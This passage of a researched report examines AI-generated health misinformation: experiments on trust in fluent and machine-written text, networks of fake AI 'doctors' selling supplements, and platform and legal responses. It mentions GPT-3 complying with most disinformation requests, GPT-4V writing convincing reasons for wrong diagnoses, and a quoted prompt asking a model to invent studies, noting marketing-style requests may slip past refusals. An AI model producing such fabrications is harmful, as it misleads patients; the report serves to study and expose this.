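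Readers can't easily correct for the change by spotting which texts a machine wrote. In the Twitter quiz, participants attributed 63% of the human tweets and 63% of the GPT-3 tweets to a person. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for answers to medical questions. Its 98 participants identified the source correctly 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for accurate AI answers and 50% for less accurate ones. Their confidence was about the same whether they guessed right or wrong.

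### Why easy text seems true

*Processing fluency* is the ease with which a reader takes in a text. In a 1999 experiment, reported in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, 229 students judged 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". Some statements appeared in colours that were easy to read on the white screen, and others in colours that were a little harder to read. The students judged the easier-to-read statements true more often. The colours had nothing to do with geography, so the ease of reading must have affected their judgement.

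The effect in the colour experiment was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. It also came from how visible the text was, which language models don't improve because almost any web page is already legible. A review by Schwarz (2020) distinguishes ease of perceiving text from ease of understanding it, and links fluency to judgements of trust and risk as well as truth. Models mainly make text easier to understand, by producing well-organised sentences in a sensible order, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about them.

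Repetition has a stronger effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to rate the truth of 60 plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared every time and others only once. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the others did not change. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. It averages about half a standard deviation, and it can occur even when researchers say the source is unreliable or when the statement is as implausible as "The earth is a perfect square".

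The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. This habit is often sensible, because if most of what people hear is true, a familiar statement is more likely to be true than an unfamiliar one. But it makes people easier to mislead when one person can publish the same claim in a hundred different wordings. So if the same readers see a claim more than once, the volume of text that models can produce may affect belief more than the polish of any single article.

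A third line of research concerns statements that sound deep but mean nothing. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) arranged buzzwords at random into grammatical sentences and asked people how profound they were. An invented wellness example is "Cellular stillness awakens the body's natural coherence". Some people were much more inclined than others to find such sentences profound. According to the University of Bath's *The pseudo, the profound and the pseudo-profound*, the researchers concluded that a general bias towards accepting statements as true may be part of the reason.

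This result applies best to the vaguest wellness writing, about energy and balance, but most false health claims have a clear meaning. Calling a sentence profound also doesn't show that a reader believes it, let alone that they would buy a supplement because of it.

### Clinical language shielding

In *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, Malkoç (2026) proposes a mechanism specific to medicine called *clinical language shielding*, in which a false claim is wrapped in medical terminology, plausible clinical reasoning, and invented or distorted citations. Readers take the professional language as a sign of credibility and do not evaluate the claim itself. Malkoç says nobody has yet validated the concept, and offers a testable hypothesis that people will believe and follow the same false claim more when it is written in clinical terms than in everyday language.

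The evidence that Malkoç cites is indirect. The experiment by Omar, Sorin and colleagues on false recommendations in hospital notes measured whether models flagged the claims, not whether readers believed them. Malkoç also cites a randomised experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate, while accurate explanations gave no significant improvement. That experiment did not compare clinical wording with everyday wording.

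Clinical language shielding also partly conflicts with processing fluency, because medical jargon is hard to read. If ease of reading makes a claim seem true, "this tea is good for your liver" should be more convincing than "this infusion upregulates hepatic phase II conjugation", but Malkoç's hypothesis predicts the opposite.

The same text could have both effects if its technical terms suggest expertise and its clear structure makes it easy to follow. The AI answers that Shekar and colleagues used fit this description. These answers had average scores between 20 and 31 on a standard readability formula, where higher scores mean easier text and anything below 30 counts as very difficult. The doctors' answers scored about 25, which is within the same range. Yet in the second experiment, participants rated their understanding of the AI answers at about 4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for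 the doctors' answers. The formula uses only word and sentence length, so it doesn't measure how well an answer is organised.

### GPT-3's tweets helped more than they harmed

In the Twitter quiz, AI disinformation was more convincing than the human kind by three percentage points, a result people often cite. Participants rejected 89% of GPT-3's false tweets and 92% of those written by people. The gap was four times as large for true tweets, but there participants judged GPT-3's more accurately, accepting 84% of them and 72% of those written by people.

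These figures also show how often participants believed each kind of tweet. They believed 84% of GPT-3's true tweets and 11% of its false ones, compared with 72% and 8% for the human tweets. GPT-3's writing raised belief in true tweets much more than in false ones, so participants judged its tweets more accurately overall (87% against 82%). If fluent text simply made people credulous, their accuracy should not have improved.

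The participants also judged GPT-3's tweets faster, taking about 20 seconds on average compared with 26 for the human tweets. Spitale and colleagues found that tweet length did not explain the difference. GPT-3's text could have been easier to process, but the experiment did not vary fluency on its own. GPT-3's tweets may also have stated their claims more directly, with fewer jokes, abbreviations and references to other conversations.

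The selection of tweets may have affected the comparison too. GPT-3 produced the requested disinformation in 80 of 102 attempts, and the quiz included only its tweets from successful requests. The human tweets came from a Twitter search and had not been written to be clear to strangers in a quiz. Participants also knew they were supposed to find false tweets, which probably made them more suspicious than someone scrolling through a feed. Baydili and colleagues warn against concluding from these short texts that AI is more persuasive on all health topics. GPT-3 is now several generations old, and the quiz is best read as early evidence that a model could match people at this kind of writing.

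### Low-accuracy answers and doctors' answers

Shekar and colleagues, whose work later appeared in *NEJM AI*, tested longer and more practical text. They took 150 patient questions and doctors' answers to them from HealthTap, an online service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the accuracy of each AI answer. The researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and the rest as low accuracy, then chose 30 from each group and 30 doctors' answers.

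The researchers ran three experiments with about 100 people each. In the second, 96 participants each read ten randomly chosen questions with answers, without knowing who had written the answers. The table gives their average ratings. Validity is the share of answers that participants called valid, and the other ratings are out of 5.

| Rating | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
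| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers slightly higher than the doctors' answers on every measure, but only the difference in understanding was statistically significant. They rated the high-accuracy AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' on everything except willingness to follow the advice. Participants were therefore reasonable in rating accurate AI answers above less accurate ones, and their main mistake was rating the doctors' answers no higher than the low-accuracy AI answers.

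An answer was classed as "low accuracy" if three of the four physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so many of these answers may have been incomplete or doubtful without being false. These physicians also knew that AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Physicians who did know the source rated the AI answers much lower. Some answers may therefore have been classed as low accuracy partly because the physicians knew AI had written them.

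The doctors' answers also set a low standard for comparison. PsyPost notes that doctors usually volunteer on such forums and may not have been trying to write their best answers. Some of the published examples are hasty and full of errors. One begins by repeating most of the patient's question, and another refers to a baby as "it's". Participants who preferred GPT-3's tidy paragraphs might have liked equally tidy ones from doctors just as much.

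The study does support the narrower but still worrying conclusion that ordinary readers did not notice problems for which physicians marked answers down, and that they were about as willing to follow those answers as a doctor's. But the participants were only pretending to be the patient. Someone with a real lump or rash might be more careful, or more desperate for an answer.

### Explanations that raise and lower accuracy

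The Columbia and MIT experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of machine-written prose, because it showed some participants an AI's verdict with an explanation and others the verdict alone. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) released it as *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, and *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026 under a different title.

The researchers showed 623 people without medical training photographs of skin and asked whether each showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Every participant judged 12 photographs, with and without help from an AI that was right about ten and wrong about two. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. A second also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, and a third saw similar photographs with the same diagnosis. The fourth read an explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI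 model that can interpret images.

A separate program made the prediction, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for it, even when the prediction was wrong. In one case, its text supported a false diagnosis of melanoma by stating that the two halves of a harmless mole did not match.

| What participants saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
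| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

These figures are changes in diagnostic accuracy in percentage points, although Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* gives them as "about 13%" and "about 21%". With ten right predictions and two wrong ones, the written explanation should raise accuracy by (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12, or about 7.7 points. This matches the overall gain that Xu and colleagues report, which confirms the unit.

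Most of the harm came from the wrong prediction. Without an explanation, it lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, and adding a written explanation lowered it by another 6.5. When the AI was right, the explanation raised accuracy by a further 4.8 points. If these effects didn't depend on how accurate the AI was, written explanations would help laypeople on balance only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

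In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes one of the researchers as saying that a wrong model hurts performance more than a right one helps. This is partly because participants were already right about 70% of the time without help, so a correct AI could add at most 30 points, while a wrong one could take away 70. If they started from 70% both on the photographs the AI got right and on those it got wrong, the written explanation produced 44% of the largest possible gain and 30% of the largest possible loss. By that measure, people were somewhat more likely to follow right advice than wrong advice.

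More troublingly, the quality of the explanation mattered little. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, participants' preference for written explanations over heat maps was most noticeable among the explanations the dermatologists rated poor. Zewe reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. A vague sentence about an irregular border fits many moles, and a reader who looks for irregularity will usually find some.

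The experiment also included 153 primary care physicians, whose accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong. Xu told Columbia that experts can check an explanation against what they know, while for others it may become "part of the evidence that convinces them". That is plausible, but the physicians also had a much harder task, because they had to name the disease without a list of options. Without AI help, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy couldn't have fallen by 21 points. Xu and colleagues state that the two tasks are not directly comparable. They also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did.

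The physicians' resistance depended on whether they had formed their own opinion first. When they saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation before making a diagnosis, the share who deferred to the AI rose by 19 percentage points, more than for any other kind of explanation. Xu and colleagues warn that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so confidence rather than fluency could explain some of the effect.

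### The effect of a stated source

In Xu's experiment, all participants knew that an AI was advising them. Online, readers often see a human name or no name, and their beliefs about the author affect their trust separately from the text.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, tested whether people judge medical advice differently when they think an AI helped write it. In two experiments with 2,280 people in total, everyone read the same advice on four subjects, including quitting smoking and acid reflux. The researchers told each person that the advice came from a physician, an AI, or a physician working with an AI. In the first experiment, people rated the advice about 0.28 standard deviations less reliable when they thought it came from an AI, and they still rated it less reliable when they thought a physician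 had worked with the AI. In the second, they were also less willing to follow it. The label made no difference to how easy they found the advice to understand.

Participants' actions did not match these ratings. At the end of the second experiment, they could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice, and 18.5% did so for the AI, compared with 19.3% for the physician. Saving a link takes little commitment, but the similar rates suggest that the lower ratings may not keep people away from chatbots.

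Similarly, Landrum and colleagues found that advice from a human nurse scored 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, compared with 3.13 for a specialised "AI nurse" and 3.21 for ChatGPT. People also trust doctors less when they use AI for paperwork. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician's trustworthiness at 3.88 when the description did not mention AI and 3.66 when it said the physician used AI for administrative work.

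These results are compatible with the preference for AI answers in Shekar's experiment, because people seem to like what models write but dislike being told that a model wrote it. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied the real author and the stated author independently. Their 142 online participants trusted text by a language model more than text by human professionals, and trusted text labelled as human more than text labelled as AI. A laboratory study with 40 people supported both findings.

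Machine-written text under a doctor's name should then get both advantages. Shekar's third experiment gives one reason to doubt that this extends to false text. A randomly assigned label saying that a doctor had written the answers raised trust in the high-accuracy AI answers but had no significant effect on trust in the low-accuracy ones. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, though, because its 100 participants were divided among three labels and three kinds of answer.

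Professionals also favor text they think an expert wrote. The licensed mental health clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* could not tell AI advice from expert advice, but they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. It is unclear whether this belief raised their ratings, because clinicians who liked an answer may have guessed that an expert wrote it. Reis and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning author labels at random.

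Some researchers expect the opposite bias, towards machines. The *machine heuristic*, a term Malkoç credits to Sundar, is the tendency to assume that whatever a machine produces is objective and accurate. It applies only when readers know a machine was involved, so it can't explain their trust in a blog post that appears to be by a person. The lower ratings for content labelled as AI also count against it as a general rule. Landrum and colleagues predicted that AI advice on egg freezing would seem less politically biased than a nurse's, but it did not. The test was weak because the typical participant saw no bias from any source.

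The machine heuristic may apply to people who distrust doctors. In the same experiment, participants who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent, but did not rate ChatGPT that way. The correlation for the AI nurse was 0.18, so scepticism accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings. Landrum and colleagues had not predicted this result, so it needs repeating. If it holds, the readers most drawn to alternative medicine could also be the most open to a chatbot that presents itself as a health specialist.

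All these effects may be weaker outside experiments, where people often overlook who wrote something. Landrum and colleagues excluded anyone who could not identify the source of the advice. Reis and colleagues excluded 137 people for the same reason in their second experiment.

### Length, completeness and politeness

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. The experiment was not specifically about health, but there seems to be no reason the result would not apply to health text.

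Length can't explain every preference for machine-written text. The tweets in Spitale's quiz were about the same length, and in Shekar's study the AI answers averaged 40 to 44 words, compared with 47 for the doctors' answers. Chatbots now often write several hundred words in reply to a health question, so length probably influences readers more in everyday use than it did in either experiment.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether correct or incorrect, and made them less likely to ask a follow-up question. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people who used a model to check claims had an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they judged a claim wrongly. Neither studied health advice specifically. In both, as in Xu's experiment,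 readers may have responded to the presence of reasons rather than to how well the model expressed them.

Completeness is harder to rule out as a reason for this trust. In Shekar's second experiment, readers rated high-accuracy AI answers highest for both completeness and trust, followed by low-accuracy AI answers and then doctors' answers. They may have trusted the AI answers because they covered more of the question, which would be fairly sensible. Trust could also have raised the completeness ratings, since readers who trust an answer may be less likely to notice what it leaves out.

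None of these experiments isolates politeness. Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference in emotional tone between the AI's and doctors' answers, but their software measured whether the words were positive or negative, and a curt answer can be positive. Reis and colleagues found that people rated the same words as less empathetic when they thought an AI had written them, so ratings of warmth depend partly on who people think wrote the text.

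A better experiment would use a set of health claims, half true and half false. Researchers would write each claim in clinical and in everyday language, with a smooth and a clumsy version of each. They would keep the length, number of facts, politeness, citations and stated author the same. Each participant would see only one version of any claim and say whether it was true and whether they would follow it. Comparing clinical with everyday language would test Malkoç's hypothesis, and comparing smooth with clumsy versions would test fluency. The true claims would show whether a style makes people worse at spotting falsehoods or more willing to believe everything, as GPT-3's tweets seem to have done.

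Such an experiment would be difficult to run well. Physicians would have to check that each pair of versions made the same claim, because "hepatotoxic" is more precise than "bad for the liver". If style has as small an effect as colour did in 1999, and each person rates one claim, researchers would also need about 930 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need fewer if each person rated many claims.

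## Who publishes machine-written health falsehoods, and what is done about it?

Most of the publishers that investigators have found use social media to sell products such as supplements, guides and e-books. They run accounts under invented names, post health advice in the voice of a made-up doctor, monk or grandmother, and link to the products. *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, describes 232 such accounts on Facebook, in English and Spanish, with more than 81.5 million followers in total.

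One account, "Dr Alejandro Gómez", told viewers that four fruits starve cancer cells and asked them to comment "NATURAL" to receive an e-book. Other accounts claimed that coffee stops cancer, that turmeric destroys colon cancer, and that covid vaccines cause "turbo cancers", a term doctors don't recognise. About 36% of the accounts posted videos of AI-generated characters posing as doctors, and 37 accounts presented themselves as doctors. All 29 Spanish-language doctor accounts published misinformation about illness, and 12 of them published misinformation about cancer.

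Maldita.es had already investigated two other platforms in July 2026, Instagram in *From WellnessMaddie to Seu Augusto and Monk Chen* (2026) and YouTube in *YouTube's fake doctors* (2026).

| Platform | Accounts | Followers or subscribers | Posts or videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 232 | 81.5 million | not reported |
| Instagram | 250 | 53.7 million | 45,600 |
| YouTube | 1,046 | 23.7 million | 96,400 |

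Most of these accounts are new. About 77% of the Instagram profiles were created in the first half of 2026, and about 77% of the YouTube channels have been created since January 2025.

The follower totals overstate how many people follow the accounts, because one person can follow dozens of them. Some accounts also gathered followers under another name. According to Maldita.es' *The coordinated network of 250 AI slop accounts on Instagram* (2026), 131 of the Instagram profiles had changed their name at least once, and a profile that now gives skincare advice began with videos about newborn babies. View counts are better evidence that people see the material. The YouTube channels had almost 1.84 billion views, or about 19,000 per video.

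Maldita.es sorted the Instagram characters into 94 "holistic" experts, 82 bearers of ancestral wisdom such as monks and healers, 61 wise elders, and 13 religious figures. Only 25 profiles across the four groups claimed to be health professionals or looked as if they might be. A psychologist told Maldita.es that people who distrust conventional medicine may find a wise grandparent more convincing than a doctor.

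### How investigators decide that a machine was involved

To identify Instagram profiles that used AI, Maldita.es asked Google's Gemini to look for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's image and video generators add to their output. It also looked for visible watermarks from other tools, Meta's "AI info" label, statements in the biography that the account used AI, and visual errors such as extra limbs or unreadable text. Visual errors are weaker evidence than a watermark or an admission, which are both strong, and Maldita.es doesn't report how many profiles it included because of visual errors alone. For YouTube, it explains how it collected the data but not how it judged each channel.

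Maldita.es chose accounts because they looked machine-made. It found some in Instagram's feed and others through their connections to the first ones, so its figures can't measure what share of all health advice comes from AI.

Nearly all of these signs concern pictures. A SynthID watermark in a video shows that Google's software generated the doctor, but a person may have written or copied the doctor's lines. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes a creator named Harry Chang who copied the script for an AI video about a "Nigerian SECRET to CLEAN LIVER!!" from another account. In the title of his own YouTube video about it, Chang claims that the advertisement made $67,420.

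### Scripts with invented studies

The best evidence that language models write these scripts comes from *This is Medical Advice*, for which Sumter monitored 150 YouTube channels aimed at older people and examined one closely. Its presenter, "Dr. Claire Whitmore", is a supposed cardiac surgeon with over 140,000 subscribers. Sumter transcribed 101 of the channel's videos with software, used the chatbot Claude to pick out the claims, and checked the claims and citations by hand.

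The videos contained 2,276 claims, or 456 after Sumter grouped the repeats. The videos cited a study by name or journal 235 times, and Sumter could match only 28 of those citations (12%) to a real source. The rest were invented, blended from several sources, or too vague to trace, so somewhat fewer than 88% of the citations were outright inventions.

The channel's most popular video, with 1.1 million views, argues that high blood pressure is good for older people. Three of the four studies it cites don't exist. The fourth, SPRINT, is a real trial of nearly 10,000 people, but its results contradict the video. Among participants over 75, aiming for a systolic pressure of 120 instead of 140 cut the risk of death by around a third. Sumter adds that doctors still debate how hard to treat very old and frail patients.

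Invented references can be deliberate, although Sumter at first assumed that they were ordinary hallucinations. Sumter later collected the prompts that people share in groups and paid courses on running such channels. One reads "Invent and quote a statistic from a fictional but credible study". Others specify the number of participants, the length of the study and the size of the effect. The prompts also include instructions for creating a fictional patient with a name, age and background, and give Margaret and Harold as examples. Anyone who uses such a prompt knows that the study and the patient aren't real, so the result is disinformation even if some of the advice is sound.

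It is less certain that the owner of the Whitmore channel used these particular prompts. The videos mention 281 patients, including 36 Margarets and 11 Harolds, which is consistent with the prompts, but models also tend to repeat certain names. When Sumter asked ChatGPT 100 times for a convincing name for a female doctor on such a channel, "Dr. Margaret Ellis" appeared in 38% of the replies and "Dr. Claire Whitmore" in 7%.

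Those repeated names also bear on whether a few large operators run most of the accounts. Maldita.es considers the Instagram profiles a coordinated network. Their biographies follow one formula (who the expert is, why to trust them, what followers will gain, where to click), and six of the characters are called Chen. Unrelated sellers who took the same course and used the same chatbot would also produce similar accounts. But that doesn't so easily explain why 57.4% of the profiles follow others in the set, or why two sales websites for different monks' guides carry the same review from "María R." Some of the accounts probably belong to the same owner, while others were probably just made using the same method.

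ChatGPT refused every request in the November 2025 retest of chatbots' safeguards, but those requests were about famous myths, such as vaccines causing autism. A request for a persuasive video script about blood pressure looks much more like ordinary marketing, and a model may not flag the invented trial in it as dangerous.

### How the accounts make money

On Instagram, 56% of the profiles sold supplements, mainly through Amazon, and just under a third sold books or guides. Maldita.es' *Meta is giving its “verified” blue check to AI-generated “doctors” and “healers”* (2026) explains that each Amazon link contains a tag that belongs to the account. If a viewer follows the link and buys the product, Amazon pays the account's owner a commission. The owner doesn't need to make, store or ship anything.

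This arrangement also separates the false claim from the product. "Felipe Nutrition", whose biography mentions cardiology, told viewers that after three weeks of cinnamon, vinegar, lemon and turmeric, they wouldn't need to spend thousands of dollars on insulin or metformin. He then recommended a $39.99 yerba mate drink that would supposedly make the effect up to ten times stronger. The drink's Amazon page makes no claim about diabetes and warns that the US Food and Drug Administration hasn't evaluated the drink. The video had 3.1 million views.

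YouTube channels can also earn money before anyone buys a product. Maldita.es' *100% of cancer will disappear in 24 hours* (2026) reports that 45% of the channels receive a share of the advertising revenue from their videos. Others sell monthly memberships, at up to €24.99 on one channel, or ask for donations. Sumter estimates that medical videos can earn up to $10–20 per thousand views. At that rate, the Whitmore channel's 7 million views in six months would be worth $70,000 to $140,000, though its real income is unknown.

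An account can be sold for its audience. The person behind one Instagram account told Maldita.es they would sell it for no less than $30,000. The buyer could then change the name and character while keeping the followers.

Larger companies advertise in similar ways. Maldita.es's *Médicos falsos, apps de "bienestar" y un negocio millonario* (1 December 2026) attributes more than 22,600 advertisements on Meta's platforms in Spain to a Lithuanian multinational that promotes "wellness" apps. Maldita.es calls the advertisements fraudulent and reports that thousands of them quote doctors who don't exist. Other sellers impersonate real experts. Full Fact's *Revealed* found an account that used the likenesses of academics and a former head of Public Health England to promote supplements.

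The supplement trade doesn't depend on AI. The Star's *Facebook has a health scam problem* (2026) reports that researchers at Reset Tech found more than 350,000 Facebook advertisements for 390 unregulated supplements, but it doesn't attribute all of them to AI. AI mainly lowers the cost of trying out new characters, so a seller can test a monk, a nun and a cardiologist in the same week and keep whichever one sells.

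### Books and sales websites

Many of the books for sale are probably machine-written too. The Whitmore channel offers an $89 e-book that tells readers with signs of heart failure to turn at once to chapter 6, which doesn't exist. Sumter also found books on Amazon by various authors named Dr. Claire Whitmore, on subjects from dementia to anti-inflammatory dog food. All the books were less than six months old.

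Several of the Instagram accounts sell *200 Natural Solutions for Everyday Problems*, credited to a Marina López whom Maldita.es could not trace. Maldita.es counted 11 accounts selling the book in one article and 23 in another. Neither Sumter nor Maldita.es reports running the books through a text detector. A reference to a missing chapter is stronger evidence of machine writing than an untraceable author, because a human author would be much less likely to make that mistake, while people have long published health books under false names.

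In 2025, Originality.ai, which sells software for detecting AI text, scanned 558 books that appeared in Amazon's herbal remedies section between January and September of that year and judged 82% of them likely to be machine-written. This figure depends on the accuracy of the company's own product, and it doesn't measure how many of the books contain false advice.

There is less evidence about websites. At least 17 of the sales sites linked from the Instagram profiles lacked basic information that Spanish law requires, such as a legal notice, but Maldita.es points out that this doesn't make them fraudulent.

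### How much of TikTok's health advice is machine-made?

In *1 in 5 top TikTok videos in life-impacting industries are now AI-generated*, the British marketing agency Hallam tried to measure the share of top videos made with AI. It opened a new account, searched for 25 terms, and reviewed 1,198 of the top results. It judged 235 of them (19.6%) to be AI-generated or AI-assisted.

Only five of the 25 TikTok search terms Hallam examined were about health. Of the first 50 videos for "health tips", 42 (84%) showed signs of AI. The shares were 44% for "fitness", 28% for "doctor advice", 24% for "nutrition tips" and 18% for "mental health tips". The widely reported figure of 40% is the average of these five shares. It depends heavily on the choice of search terms, since the average without "health tips" is 28.5%. The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*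 describes the 40% as a share of the most-viewed health videos on the platform, but it comes from the top search results for five phrases.

Hallam's reviewers relied on signs such as synthetic voices, repetitive scripts, caption styles and AI-generated music. Hallam gives no error rate for these judgements and doesn't report whether two reviewers would have agreed. The "AI-assisted" category is also broad, since it could include a nurse who adds AI music to an accurate video about hand-washing. Hallam didn't test whether any of the videos were true.

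TikTok told The Next Web that the findings came "from a marketing agency with commercial interests" and didn't accurately reflect its platform. Hallam does sell advice on search and social media, and its report includes recommendations for brands, so an independent repeat would be useful. But in the quoted reply, TikTok didn't identify any videos that Hallam misjudged or offer a figure of its own. The result for "health tips" is high enough that AI was probably common in those search results even if the reviewers made many mistakes.

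On average, AI videos received fewer likes than the others (44,500 against 69,400) and fewer comments, but about 9% more shares. A few very widely shared videos could account for the difference in shares.

### What the platforms forbid and what they remove

The platforms already have rules against much of this. Meta forbids accounts that misrepresent their identity to deceive people, and advertisements that promise to cure incurable diseases such as diabetes. TikTok bans impersonation and misleading AI-generated content. Amazon doesn't allow commissions on social media posts that contain false or deceptive material.

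Platforms enforce their rules unevenly. Maldita.es reported 20 videos to YouTube, one from each of 20 channels that directly promised to cure cancer, and all 20 were still online 72 hours later. After fact-checkers at Spain's public broadcaster asked Meta about three fake influencers, the company removed two but kept "Paco del Campo", who has over a million followers, according to Polskie Radio. The Reset Tech researchers described Meta's enforcement of its advertising rules as "inconsistent, retroactive and delayed". Meta told The Star that it had removed the advertisements the researchers had found.

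TikTok seems to do better, at least by its own count. Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) investigated 18 accounts that it had found within hours. According to The Next Web, the investigation also noted that TikTok removes most violating material proactively. Both findings can be true, because a platform can remove most of a very large number of videos and still leave enough for anyone to find.

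Some of the platforms' services make these accounts look more credible. Maldita.es found 25 AI characters with Meta's blue "verified" badge, which is part of a paid service that also promises greater visibility. Applicants normally must submit photo identification and show their face in their profile picture. But Meta may instead verify some users based on their activity across its products, including how long they have used a name and how complete their profile is. Maldita.es suggests that an invented healer with matching Facebook and Threads profiles could pass that check.

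Maldita.es' *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* (2026) examines 25 supposed doctors whose videos had over 397 million views. It proposes that platforms take special care with usernames containing "Dr" and with characters in white coats who link to unevaluated products. Meta replied in August that it was investigating the accounts and had acted against some of them.

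Stricter filters would also remove posts by real doctors and patients. In *Basta de silenciar la información sobre salud reproductiva, Meta*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Pinsof and York (2026) say that Meta may remove a post merely for discussing prescription medicines, abortion services or one's own medical experiences. So Meta both leaves up false cures and takes down accurate information. Removing more posts won't fix both problems unless Meta also gets better at distinguishing false health claims from accurate ones.

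### Laws on posing as a doctor

California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, extends older rules on medical titles to companies that develop or deploy AI systems. It bars them from using terms in a system's advertising or functions to imply that a licensed human professional is providing the advice. The law plainly covers a chatbot that introduces itself as a doctor, but it is less clear whether it covers a finished video in which an invented doctor reads a script. The older rules against falsely claiming to be a physician may apply to whoever publishes such a video.

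Other American measures were still proposals in May 2026. Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* reported that month that California was debating a bill that would explicitly ban deepfakes of doctors, and that the American Medical Association (AMA) was asking federal and state lawmakers to close legal gaps. The AMA's *Deepfake "doctors" are a problem* presents its framework for protecting physicians' identities. Such protection would help a surgeon whose face a seller has copied, but it would not apply to an invented doctor like "Dr. Claire Whitmore."

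Spain's criminal code punishes people who practise a profession such as medicine without the required degree, and more severely if they also publicly claim to be qualified. The Spanish Supreme Court has considered staging in such cases, which could matter for videos set in a consulting room.

Laws of this kind apply to only a small part of the trade. Of the 250 Instagram profiles, 25 posed as health professionals. Other characters, such as grandmothers and monks, don't need a licence. If platforms and prosecutors concentrated on fake doctors, sellers could switch to these characters. The owner of "Dr. Marlon Campbell" has already changed that account's character for other reasons, from a lemon in a white coat to a doctor with Asian features and then to a Black American doctor.

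### Laws on health claims and on AI labels

Consumer-protection law applies whichever character an advertisement uses. In the United States, advertisers must have evidence for their health claims, and since October 2024 a Federal Trade Commission rule has banned consumer testimonials from people who don't exist. A Spanish decree from 1996 forbids advertisements for products with a supposed health purpose from using testimonials by health professionals, celebrities, or real or alleged patients. It would make testimonials from invented characters such as Margaret and Harold illegal in a supplement advertisement even if everything they said about the supplement were true.

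These laws are old and clear, but authorities have to find the seller to enforce them. YouTube lists a country for only 717 of the 1,046 channels, and those are spread over 54 countries.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, such as Instagram and Amazon, to assess and reduce the risks that their services create, including risks to public health. In 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because X's blue badge misled users about who was behind an account. Maldita.es argues that Meta's badge has the same fault.

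Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content that resembles *existing* persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. An imitation of a real surgeon clearly qualifies. A seller who invents a surgeon could argue that no label is needed because the figure resembles no real person, though a regulator might answer that a realistic consulting room is enough to meet the definition.

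For text, the duty covers AI-written material that someone publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. It doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. An e-book seller with no medical knowledge could claim that exemption.

New York has required advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers" since June 2026, which probably explains why some of the Instagram posts have phrases such as "synthetic performer-ad" in their descriptions. This suggests that at least some sellers follow disclosure laws, perhaps because disclosure is so little trouble for them.

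### What labels change

In one video that carries Meta's AI label, "Emilio Vega" pours coconut oil and hydrogen peroxide into an ear. It has been viewed more than 6.5 million times, and viewers left comments such as "thank you, doctor". Another labelled account, in the name of a 99-year-old Amish woman, reached 3.6 million views with a claim that an ice cube under the foot stops a migraine. These cases can't show how the videos would have done without labels, and many viewers may never have noticed them.

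*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw it labeled as written by an expert AI model, others saw it labeled as written by a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to that change, to how accurate people thought the message was, or to whether they would share it. About 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, so inattention can't explain the result.

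That experiment was about policies rather than remedies, but the health experiments by Reis and colleagues also suggest that an AI label can slightly lower people's opinion of advice without much changing what they do.

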